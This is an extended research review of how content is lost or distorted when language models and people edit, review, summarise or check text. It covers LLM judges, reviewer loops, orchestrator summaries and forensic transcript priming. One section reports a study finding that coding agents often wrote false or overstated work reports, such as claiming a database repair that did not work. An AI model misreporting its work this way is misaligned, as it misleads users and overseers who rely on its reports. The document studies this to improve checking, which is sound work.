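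| Judge | Bare change | Surrounding text rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages with a valid response in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised the rate of wrong approval by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved a bare change but rejected the same change in a rewrite. Gemma was judging its own rewrites and approved the most, but it was also the most lenient with bare changes, so the test doesn't show that it favoured its own work.

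The checklist required judges to check each factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim, among other things. It also stated that a change in certainty was enough to reject a passage, even if the gist matched. With these instructions, the rate of wrong approval fell by 76.0 percentage points for DeepSeek and 54.5 for Gemma. It fell by 34.2 points for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM, leaving both with no wrong approvals.

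The last instruction may have mattered as much as the list, because judges sometimes mentioned a change and approved it anyway. In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change on its own but approved it as part of a rewrite, calling the shift from "often" to "always" minor. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the changed frequency. In 13 of Qwen's 27 wrong approvals of rewrites, its explanation included both the original qualifier and the new one. Some of these judges may have detected the difference but applied a looser standard than Kaliutau intended.

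### Limits of the judge test

The checklist's success in this test does not show how many good edits it would block, because the test included no faithful paraphrases. Every extensive rewrite contained a planted error, so a judge that rejected all of them would have scored perfectly. The only acceptable texts were originals with a heading added. The judges approved nearly all of these, although GLM accepted slightly fewer with the checklist (69 of 77) than without it (74 of 78).

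A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible unplanned change of meaning in 20, as well as the planted one. Judges that wrongly approved these rewrites may therefore have missed two errors instead of one, and judges that rejected them when using the checklist may have found only the unplanned change.

All four judges were fairly small models, a single model wrote the rewrites, and one person selected the test cases. Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's standards for complete responses and for handling the control texts. The direction of the results is more certain, because all eight comparisons would remain positive whatever the missing responses had been.

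### A second model as a safety check

These results matter for pipelines because an editor that changes a qualifier has often reworded the sentences around it too. A simple text comparison will find a single changed word. After a full rewrite, almost every word differs, so a developer is more likely to need a model to judge the meaning, and the judges in the test were less reliable on full rewrites.

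If an editor overstates a claim in 10 of every 100 passages it rewrites, the judge would approve about eight of the ten at DeepSeek's rate without the checklist, and about two at GLM's rate. These rates come from planted changes and may not hold for an editor's natural errors. Kaliutau points out that after any error gets through, the next reader or system may see only that the text passed the check and never see the original qualifier.

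Larger models can also have trouble judging whether an edit preserved the original. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents preserved the originals, then compared its ratings with those of their specialised programs. Across 9,851 examples, the rank correlation was 0.63. It fell to 0.47 for documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, where missing text was no longer an obvious sign of damage. The model tended to overrate damaged documents because they still looked much like the originals.

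### Editing summaries to match an article

Models can also use editing to make a text more faithful. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) used one model as both critic and editor. The critic compares a summary with the news article and scores its faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the score is below 5, the model edits the summary in a separate session, again with the full article. In most versions, it must first identify the wrong passage, the type of error or both. The critic then scores the new summary, and the process repeats until a summary scores 5 or the editor has made five attempts.

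Four models edited unfaithful summaries from a collection called DeFacto, and the results were scored on two automatic measures of faithfulness. The first measure generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the article. The models raised the average score from 1.92 to between 2.33 and 2.67, while human editors raised it to 2.55. The second measure tests whether the article supports the relationships between words in the summary. The models raised this score from 0.70 to between 0.77 and 0.86, while human editors raised it to 0.91.

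People also checked 292 summaries that GPT-4 had edited using the best prompt. Of these, 203 were consistent with the article and 89 still contained errors. Lee and colleagues don't report how many were consistent before editing. In a separate sample of 100, people's average rating for consistency rose from 3.47 to 3.73 after editing. They also report "editing success rates" of up to 99%, but these count every unfaithful summary that the model changed, whether or not the change was correct.

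It probably helped that this system's editor was asked to remove inconsistencies and had the article to check against in every round. In DELEGATE-52, by contrast, each edit started from the latest version of the document, so the model had no original to consult once an error had entered. Abdulhai and colleagues' essays had no outside source, because the student's draft was the only record of what the student meant.

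The starting texts also differed. Every summary in DeFacto needed correction, so the editor had no chance to introduce errors into a faithful one. In DELEGATE-52 the documents all started out correct, so any change left after the round trip was damage. The critic also let the summary system leave a text unchanged, although on another collection the critics' balanced accuracy was only 0.65 to 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Lee and colleagues didn't test the system without the article, so it isn't possible to tell from their results how much each feature contributed.

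Even with the article, the system sometimes made summaries worse. In one summary about a Russian bill on issuing passports, the editor, an older open-weight model called Mixtral, corrected the wrong part and added a claim about a "brown threat" to Russian speakers in Ukraine. It spent the next two rounds revising the added material, moving further from the article's main point. The summary's faithfulness score fell from 3.86 after the first round to 1.53 after the third, when the critic judged it completely faithful and the editing stopped.

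## Experiments on agents' answers and reports

An agent may return an answer, such as the solution to a problem, or a report of what it did and found. Other models then review the answer or condense the report, and either step can lose correct content. Most experiments concern answers because researchers can score them automatically.

### Reviewing and revising an answer

In many agent systems, an executor model produces an answer, and a reviewer model either accepts it or rejects it with a written critique. After a rejection, the executor receives its own answer and the critique, and tries again. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, used a simple version of this loop with a single revision, which became the final answer even if the original was correct.

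The reviewer in this loop can't change the answer itself, so damage requires two mistakes. The reviewer must reject a correct answer, and the executor must then replace it with a wrong one:

damage rate = share of correct answers rejected × share of those that the executor makes wrong

### Condensing results into summaries

An orchestrator has more control over the text, because it decides what later steps will receive. Zhu and colleagues published the prompts for their orchestrator, which alternates between planning work and auditing results. In the audit, the model checks a worker agent's output against its instructions, then compresses it into a short "result summary". The audit prompt includes the warning "The Planner only sees your summary". The planning instructions are to treat files and data snippets as "Ground Truth", and to add checks only when there is a clear sign of error, which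 a missing detail is unlikely to provide.

In the example that accompanies the prompts, an audio message asks what percentage of a company's wholesale distribution channels were in Europe on March 31, 2018. The orchestrator's summary of the message mentions Europe's share but not the date. Another worker later finds figures for both 2018 and 2017. The orchestrator happens to use the 2018 figures, and the system returns 40.31%. The 2017 figures would have given about 44%, and nothing in the summary would have shown that this was the wrong year.

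Content can disappear at several points in such a system:

| Step | What the next step receives | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| A worker finishes | Its final message | Tool results it left out |
| The orchestrator records the result | A short summary | Dates, conditions and doubts |
| The orchestrator assigns more work | A new instruction | Requirements it didn't repeat |
| The orchestrator combines results | One answer | A finding from only one worker |
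| A reviewer rejects the answer | A revision | The original answer |

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses the term "hand-off loss" for a failure in which the orchestrator has a required detail but leaves it out of every instruction to its sub-agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes combining results through model-written summaries as "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it covers explicitly models how uncertain each agent's claims are.

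Zhu and colleagues' faithfulness score would catch some of these losses. It measures the share of words from the previous step's key result that reappear in the orchestrator's next query. But it can't detect additions. If the previous result was "Michael Haneke" and the next query asked about "the French director Michael Haneke", the score would be perfect even though Haneke is Austrian.

### Reviewers of different abilities

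Tanveer tested how much the choice of reviewer matters, using 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three models then each reviewed these solutions without seeing the correct answers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's mid-tier gpt-oss-20b, and the weakest, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

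| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model as executor | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and damaged none of the 52 correct answers. It rejected only one of them, and the executor kept that answer anyway. With so few answers, the true damage rate could still be as high as about 6%.

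Self-review caught more wrong answers but also rejected 18 correct ones, or 35% of all correct answers. The executor repeated its original answer in 15 of those 18 cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. In one of the three, the reviewer used a mistaken geometric argument to reject a correct count of 17 circles, and the executor changed the answer to 7. The damage was low mainly because the executor kept most of the correct answers despite the bad criticism. If it had replaced all 18 with wrong ones, final accuracy would have been 43%.

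Llama-3.1-8B changed no final answers, although adding it doubled token use. It accepted nearly everything, sometimes with a fluent explanation. In one case it accepted 6 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer was 133.

The six-point gain from self-review and the six-point gap between the two stronger reviewers could both be due to chance. The difference in how often those two reviewers rejected correct answers is much less likely to be. But with only one model in each role, the study can't show whether the benefit came from using a different model family or from the skill or caution of gpt-oss-20b. A usage limit also cut off 16% of that model's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. Complete reviews might have caught more errors, but might also have rejected more correct answers.

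A good critique helps only if it affects the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared a dedicated reviewer with a group discussion among models on 4,181 maths problems. When the dedicated reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. But its correct criticisms were much less likely than the discussion's to change the answer the system carried forward.

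### Revisions that are still wrong

When models do change an answer, the new one is often wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested five models on maths and science questions. Either three agents debated over five rounds, or a single model reviewed and revised its own answer. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

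The researchers call each change a "detection", but their only evidence is that the new answer differs from the old one. The model might have found an error, or it might have solved the problem again and reached a different result. The 53–94% range includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which leave accuracy the same, so it is not a damage rate. When GPT-4.1 agents debated competition maths problems, 84% of their changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues think voting among the agents explains much of this gain.

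They also report that less than 2% of all changes were to correct answers, but one of their own results conflicts with this. When GPT-4.1 revised its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and 34.13% of the new answers were right. About 7.4% of all answers therefore went from wrong to right. Accuracy still fell by 2.0 percentage points, so about 9.4% of all answers, or more than 40% of the changed ones, must have gone from right to wrong. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read would explain only part of the discrepancy.

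All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may revise better. Every question had a single correct answer, and the researchers caution that the pattern may not hold for open-ended writing.

### A model trained to make repairs

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) reports a clearer case of damage. Yue and Qu trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair solutions to geometry problems. The training data, drawn from 935 problems, combined corrections with examples of correct answers left unchanged. In one test, the model fixed five wrong answers but made 26 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 82.61% to 71.20%.

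Those figures imply a test set of 184 problems, with 152 answers correct before the repairs. The model therefore broke about 17% of the correct answers and fixed about 16% of the wrong ones. By the break-even formula used for transcripts, such a model does more good than harm only if more than half of the answers are wrong, and in this test set 17% were.

Yue and Qu found that the model had learned to solve each problem again instead of editing conservatively. A fresh attempt can produce a wrong answer even when the original solution was correct. The small model trained on Sinhala post-edits had the opposite problem and mostly copied its drafts. Training a model on examples of unchanged text doesn't guarantee that it will learn when to leave text alone.

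### How earlier repairs affect a checker

How strictly a model checks work can also depend on what it did earlier in the conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three open-weight models step-by-step maths solutions that human annotators had marked as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. Earlier in the conversation, the model had either checked and repaired a solution to a different problem or completed an unrelated task of similar length. The current task was worded identically in both cases.

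Earlier repair work lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with the unrelated task. The rate fell for all three models with each of five versions of the instructions. This could mean that the models had become better at recognising errors, or only that they had become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two with these measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

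criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of incorrect solutions that the model flags, and F is the share of correct solutions that it flags. The function z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes incorrect solutions from correct ones, and a higher c means it flags solutions less readily.

With no earlier exchange, Ministral-3-14B flagged 96.9% of the incorrect solutions and 69.1% of the correct ones. After repair work, it flagged 95.7% and 62.6%. Based on these rounded figures, its sensitivity (d′) was 1.37 before and 1.40 after, while its criterion (c) rose from −1.18 to −1.02, so the model had mainly become more lenient. The criterion shifted towards leniency in all 15 of the study's comparisons. No change in sensitivity was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the study was less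 able to detect changes in sensitivity than shifts in the criterion.

Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by a further four to six points when the earlier solution contained a real error for it to find and fix, so it wasn't simply repeating its last verdict.

Leniency helped here because the models reported too many errors. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 to be simply wrong. The same shift could be harmful in a checker that already misses serious errors. The effect may also not hold for all models. Two Gemma models failed a preliminary test of whether framing affected their false-alarm rates, so the main analysis excluded them. One of them reported more false alarms after repair work.

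### Losing the information needed for a check

Even a good checker may fail if earlier steps have removed the evidence. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four agents that produced financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for internal consistency. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the first agent's output, for example by changing a dollar amount by 15% to 40%.

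| Checking | Planted errors in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| At the end only | 58.4% |
| After every handoff | 16.2% |

According to Singh and Pawar, the final check failed because the earlier agents had removed the information it needed. In their illustration, the first agent gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. A checker can still compare this figure directly with the filing. The analyst then reports an 8.3% increase, which a checker can test only by finding the previous year's figure and repeating the calculation. The writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer, which has no filing to consult, approves the reasoning. An 8.3% increase to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the correct figure would have meant a fall of 4%.

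A separate test supports this explanation. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's text but only 50.9% in the final report. For a program that compared numbers with reference data, the detection rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Some of the decline may have occurred simply because agents left some of the errors out of their text.

The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is much weaker evidence. The final check could detect errors but couldn't correct them, because no later agent received its findings, so the 2.3-point difference probably reflects random variation between runs. The checks at each handoff did pass corrections to the next agent, so a fairer comparison would let the final checker send the report back for revision.

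Singh and Pawar also state that the check on the writer's text misses 89.3% of errors. That figure is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those earlier checks had already removed. Only 24.6% of the errors remained by then, and the check caught about 43% of those, or 10.7% of the original total. Checking early still has a clear advantage, since the check on the first agent's text caught 75.4% of the errors while they were still plain figures.

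Checking at every handoff lowered the average quality score to 3.93 out of 5, from 4.44 with a single check at the end. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap. The score measured internal consistency without the source documents, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a gap.

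### Answers and records

When a model wrongly revises a maths answer, it replaces correct content with something that seems more plausible, as it does when it edits a transcript badly. But the evidence for a maths answer is the problem itself, which a reviewer still has at the end of the pipeline. The reviewer can ignore the first solution, solve the problem again and compare the results.

A model can't work out from general knowledge what someone said or did, such as whether a patient said "hair" or "hearing", or whether a coding agent ran a test before reporting that it had passed. It needs the recording or the log to find out. Running the test again shows whether the code passes now, after any changes, but not whether the agent ran the test before making its report.

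Answers and transcripts need different standards for editing. An editor can replace a solution to a maths problem with a completely new one, as long as the new one is correct. A transcript has to match what the speaker said, so if a speaker gives the wrong date for a battle, an editor that inserts the right date has introduced an error.

Scoring only the final answer misses most changes to the text around it. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to judge the reasoning in 195 geometry solutions with correct answers. It found only 12 adequately supported, although it may have been too strict where the written description of a diagram was incomplete. An editor could rewrite the reasoning in all 195 solutions without changing the accuracy score.

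Agent reports often contain both facts from outside sources and statements about what the agent did. A reader can check a revenue figure in the company's filing, but needs the log to confirm which files the agent opened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the log of executed tool calls from the two texts the agent writes, its plan and its report. The study sorts the contents of all three into six types of action to compare what the agent planned, did and reported.

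### Direct evidence on rewritten reports

There is little direct evidence about what happens when a second model rewrites an agent's report. None of the studies above compares the agent's log, its original report and the orchestrator's version to count the errors fixed and introduced, as researchers have done with audio and transcripts. The studies therefore don't measure how often orchestrators make correct statements wrong.

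The best evidence on the accuracy of agent reports concerns what agents write about their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). It separately analyzed 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the work. One agent reported that it had repaired a database, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

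An orchestrator that receives such a report may lack the evidence to correct its many errors. The researchers' detector, which compared each report with the preceding log, scored 93.06% on a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms. That result doesn't apply to a model that sees only the report.

Details can also disappear when one agent combines the work of several. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) inserted unique labels, such as the exact name of a data source, and traced how far they travelled through a team of agents. On average, the labels travelled 94.0% of the way with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B but only 62.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Losses were greater where agents merged several inputs than in simple chains, because the merging agent tended to drop requirements that appeared in only a minority of its inputs.

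In one example, one agent specified a verified software package and another specified a different one. The final configuration was complete and valid but omitted the verified package. The tracing method requires an exact match, so it counts a reworded label as lost. It also can't detect when a label survives but the meaning of the sentence around it has changed.

Merging can also discard a correct answer. *PoTRE* (2026) examined tasks in which at least one agent was right but more agents agreed on a wrong answer. The model that combined their work recovered the correct answer in 22% to 41% of these cases, while choosing the most common answer would have recovered none. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system in which a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, but two other agents called them normal. The system's final answer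 followed the majority, and the correct finding appeared only in the record of the discussion.

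## Experiments with human listeners and checkers

Many pipelines end with a person who checks the text against the recording. A wrong transcript can change what people report hearing, because they rely partly on their expectations when they listen. Researchers have measured this effect with recordings from criminal cases and have recently begun testing how well people correct transcripts made by speech recognisers.

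### Sounds and expectations

Harrington explains in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a UK House of Lords committee, that listeners combine bottom-up information (the sounds themselves) with top-down information (what they know about the context). When a recording is very poor, listeners depend more on context, so they can easily convince themselves that they heard a phrase they were expecting. Bayes' rule also gives expectations more influence when the evidence is weak, but this helps only if the expectations are well founded.

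Priming occurs when a suggested wording or a background story changes what a person hears. Psychologists also use the term for other effects, such as people recognising a word like "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor", which is well established according to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*. The dispute in the article's title is over whether words can also prime attitudes and behaviour.

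### Two wrong phrases in a murder recording

In an Australian murder trial, a detective's transcript of a secret police recording included the words "At the start we made a pact", which helped the prosecution obtain a guilty verdict. Later research showed that this phrase was wrong. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, tested how easily people would accept it compared with an invented phrase, "Adelaide bank account". Fraser chose the invented phrase because syllables elsewhere in the recording vaguely suggested it.

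The 76 participants were native English speakers with average to excellent hearing. They first listened to one minute of the recording, knowing only that it might be forensic. They could replay it as often as they liked, and they typed what they heard into four boxes, one for each 15 seconds. The survey software then randomly assigned each person one of the two phrases to find in the recording. Finally, they could transcribe the minute again.

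The cold transcripts show how unclear the recording was. In the third box, 93% of participants wrote "money", but they agreed on little else. One wrote "money barbeque garden shed" and another "bank account money".

| Response | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before seeing it | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Later "definitely heard" it in the expected place | 25 of 37 | 6 of 39 |
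| Later "thought they heard" it there | 12 of 37 | 5 of 39 |
| Wrote the full phrase there in the second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

All 37 people in the first group located the bank phrase. In the second group, 11 of 39 (28%) located the pact phrase in the expected place, and two others thought they heard it elsewhere. The paper's discussion gives 31% for the expected place, which would be 12 people.

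The more plausible wrong phrase therefore misled far more people. Before Fraser suggested anything, 19 participants had written "bank account" at that point in the recording, though not "Adelaide". Four people in the pact group wrote the full bank phrase in their second transcript without having been shown it. Nobody wrote anything like the pact phrase without seeing it first, and neither had any of the many hundreds of people who heard the recording in earlier research.

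The experiment used only two phrases, so it can't show exactly why one was more persuasive. The bank phrase fitted the sounds better, but it also suited a conversation in which nearly everyone had heard the word "money". The two phrases also came from different parts of the recording, so participants weren't choosing between them for the same sounds.

Agreement among listeners was poor evidence that they were right. The bank phrase matches the rhythm of a few syllables but leaves out others before, between and after them. Of the 24 people who wrote it in their second transcript, 23 wrote no words around it. Fraser concludes that nobody knows what the speaker said there.

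Being asked to find a phrase implies that it is in the recording, so some participants may have agreed out of politeness. But politeness can't easily explain why the wrong phrase also changed how they interpreted words elsewhere in the recording. In their transcripts of the first 15 seconds, where the bank phrase was not supposed to be, only 3% of participants had written "bank" when listening cold. After seeing the bank phrase, 11 of 30 (37%) did. Several commented that they could hear more now that they knew the recording was about a bank account.

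### The effect of a background story

Unlike jurors and detectives, Fraser's participants knew almost nothing about the case. *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) had used the same recording to study the effect of knowing about the case. In two experiments, people heard an excerpt without a transcript and then with suggested and alternative versions. The first experiment gave them no context, while the second began with a story about the case and the question the recording was meant to settle. Knowing the story greatly increased acceptance of the police transcript, even though it was plainly inaccurate.

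The figure of 28% for listeners who located the pact phrase without any story may therefore understate the phrase's effect in court. The detective's transcript also shows how expectations can favour one interpretation over another. The case involved money, banks and a connection with Adelaide, so "Adelaide bank account" would have been useful to the prosecution. But the prosecution argued that the murder was jointly planned, and the detective transcribed part of the passage where others heard the bank phrase as if it were a further reference to the pact.

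Accurate, relevant context can also help, but good and bad information influence interpretation in the same way, both for a human transcriber and for an editor model with a list of likely terms. For this reason, forensic laboratories often limit what transcribers know about a case.

### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, tested whether a checker would notice when a suggested phrase is doubtful, using four seconds of heavy breathing from an emergency call. David Bain made the call in New Zealand in 1994 to report finding his family murdered, and a court convicted him of the murders a year later. A police officer digitising the recording for a retrial in 2009 thought Bain had said "I shot the prick". Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that this was wrong. The jury at the retrial heard the call without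 those four seconds and found Bain not guilty.

The experiment had 50 participants, mostly students on an introductory forensic linguistics course. They all first listened without any suggested wording. Half then saw "I shot the prick", followed by "I can't breathe", a more plausible phrase that some of the experts had tentatively proposed. The other half saw the phrases in the opposite order. All participants rated their confidence at each step.

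Nobody heard "I shot the prick" at first, but about half of each group accepted the phrase after seeing it. In the group that saw it first, nearly everyone who accepted it was confident. Moments earlier, many of them had been just as willing to say they were confident they had heard something else or no words at all. All but one then abandoned the phrase when they saw "I can't breathe". The two phrases have few sounds in common, so the listeners weren't simply confusing similar words.

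These changes are slightly less dramatic because participants had to say whether Bain "might have said" the suggested phrase. Someone could reasonably answer yes to both phrases without changing their mind about either. The confidence ratings are still concerning, because they stayed high while the answers changed.

Showing people a better phrase didn't reliably stop the wrong one from influencing them. Of those who saw "I can't breathe" first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already seen "I shot the prick". Fraser and Kinoshita conclude that a wrong suggestion distracts listeners from a better one. But with groups of 25, the gap is only four people and could easily be chance. An earlier experiment they describe, with 190 participants, provides stronger support. In that experiment, the wrong phrase had a similar effect even on people who rejected it.

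Suggestions also made people more likely to hear words of any kind. At first, 19 of the 50 heard no words in the breathing. That number fell to seven after the first suggestion and six after the second. A checker who starts from a transcript may therefore never consider that the recording might contain no speech at that point.

### Correcting a recogniser's transcript

The recordings in these experiments were very unclear, but people also miss errors in transcripts of better recordings. In an experiment at the University of York, participants had to find and correct the errors in a speech recogniser's transcript. The speaker said "But yeah, no" and the recogniser wrote "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement. Harrington reports that only 40% of participants corrected this error, and that participants left many other errors uncorrected.

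The 40% figure is for a single error, not an overall success rate, and it doesn't show that priming was the cause. Some participants may have stopped listening closely, or noticed the difference and thought it unimportant. To test for priming, researchers would need a second group to transcribe the same speech from scratch. If that group wrote "no" much more often, the transcript was probably the cause.

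Harrington and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot study, possibly the same experiment, in which fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good. They call for more tests of whether a speech recogniser's transcript primes the people who check it.

To measure the errors of a recogniser called CrisperWhisper, the three researchers needed an accurate reference transcript. They made it by correcting the recogniser's output in turn, followed by several more rounds of review. Although they were trained in phonetics, they missed several errors in the early rounds. Any error they never noticed would count as correct, so their error figures may be slightly too low.

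### Errors that look and sound right

The study found 1,341 errors in five-minute extracts from thirteen speakers, and 59% were substitutions. The researchers judged each substitution by whether it kept the original meaning, whether it made sense in context, and how closely it sounded like the original. They rated similarity of sound on a three-point scale, with "problem" for "prompt" in the middle.

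| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it keep the meaning? | "along those lines" → "on those lines" | "When's he coming?" → "When did you come in?" |
| Does it make sense? | "where you live" → "the way you live" | "You support Leicester" → "You sport less time" |
| Does it sound similar? | "Sikh" → "seek" | "disabled" → "several" |

Of the recogniser's substitutions, 88.5% changed the meaning, about half made sense in context, and just over two thirds sounded at least somewhat like the original. The most troublesome group, 26.5%, changed the meaning but made sense and resembled what the speaker said. That is about 210 errors in a little over an hour of speech, or roughly three a minute. A checker who reads only the transcript has little reason to question them, and one who also listens may think the sounds match.

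Not every change of meaning was serious. Writing "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that" might not matter, but writing "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that" could matter a lot. The recogniser also swapped pronouns in 17 otherwise correct passages, such as writing "both of you" for "both of us". A checker in a police investigation would need to catch these errors, which are easy to miss.

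The proportion of troublesome errors depends on how much change of meaning the researchers tolerate. In an earlier analysis of the same group of speakers, *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley found that 32.4% of substitutions changed the meaning "considerably" but still made sense, and that 63.4% of these sounded similar to the original. About 21% of all substitutions therefore met all three conditions and would be hard to spot. The later study's figure is higher, perhaps because it counted any substitution that failed to keep the meaning.

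Speech recognisers can create such errors from hesitations. One speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", but another transcript in Harrington's evidence had "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." The false start became a complete, sensible sentence about something the speaker never mentioned.

An editor model could make the problem worse by turning nonsensical errors into plausible ones. Most readers would notice that "You sport less time" is wrong. An editor without the audio might change it to "You spend less time", which is equally wrong but reads well, so a human checker would be less likely to catch the error. This is a prediction from the error analysis, since none of these experiments compared how well people check edited and unedited transcripts.

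### Leaving words out

Human transcribers don't always fill in what they can't hear. In Harrington's experiment in *Transcription in noise*, 135 people from across the UK each transcribed 24 extracts from mock police interviews. Each extract was three to six seconds of one speaker with a standard southern English accent. Harrington added noise at three levels. At 6 decibels (dB), the speech had about four times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two were equal, and at −3 dB the noise had about twice the power of the speech.

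| Speech relative to noise | Words transcribed correctly | Omissions, as a share of errors | Wrong words, as a share of errors | Wrong words per 100 spoken (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 84.4% | 57.2% | 34.4% | 6 |
| 0 dB | 69.2% | 64.1% | 29.8% | 10 |
| −3 dB | 49.4% | 73.1% | 22.8% | 12 |

As the noise increased, a growing share of the errors were omissions. Harrington concludes that people became more conservative, leaving words out instead of guessing. But they made far more errors overall, so the number of wrong words still rose. The last column estimates that number by treating accuracy as the share of spoken words that participants got right. By this estimate, wrong words roughly doubled and omissions roughly quadrupled between the lowest and highest noise levels.

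Some of the guesses were fluent but far from the original. One speaker ended a longer sentence with "I've never got to know any of the people that work there". At the highest noise level, one participant wrote "It's hard when you spend all day working".

CrisperWhisper guessed more readily than the human listeners, supplying words for 57 of the 69 stretches that Harrington and colleagues could not make out. Omissions made up only about 37% of its errors elsewhere, a smaller share than the listeners' at any noise level. This contrast is only suggestive, because the recogniser transcribed different speakers in a quiet room. Nobody could establish what the speakers had said in the 57 stretches, so some of the guesses may have been right. A fair comparison would give people and recognisers the same noisy extracts.

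An omission can also mislead, since leaving out "not" reverses a statement and a reader may not realise that anything is missing unless the transcriber marks the gap. But unlike a guess, an unmarked gap doesn't suggest a particular wrong phrase to the next listener. The caution that people showed in noise is also easily lost. These participants had no transcript to influence them, and in the Bain experiment a single suggested phrase led most of the people who had heard no words to hear some.

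### Do transcripts prime models?

The priming experiments apply directly to people who check a model's work, though they may not apply to the model itself. A human listener's expectations and a model's prior both favour likely wording when the evidence is weak, but this is an analogy that researchers need to test. A text-only editor receives no audio, so priming can't change how it perceives the speech. The closest parallel is a model that receives a recording together with a wrong transcript.

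Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, ran a large test of this kind, with 57,602 combinations of audio and text in eight languages. Each combination paired a short recording with a transcript in which one detail was wrong, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The model then had to choose between the two versions. The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard. Billa measured how often the model followed the text anyway:

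text dominance = answers that followed the text ÷ answers that followed either the text or the audio

| Model | Correct with audio alone | Followed the wrong text over the audio | Followed the wrong text over a correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 0.9% |

The last column comes from a version of the test in which a correct transcript replaced the audio. With both sources in writing, the models almost always followed the one they were told to trust. They could also usually answer from the audio alone. Billa therefore argues that their main difficulty was weighing speech against text rather than understanding the audio.

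Some results support this explanation. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the wrong text 19.0% of the time with the standard warning, but 3.8% of the time when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Changing how far the model trusted the text therefore made a large difference, even with the same audio. *DEAF* (2026), a test of whether audio models use acoustic evidence, similarly concludes that the bottleneck is "not perception but trust".

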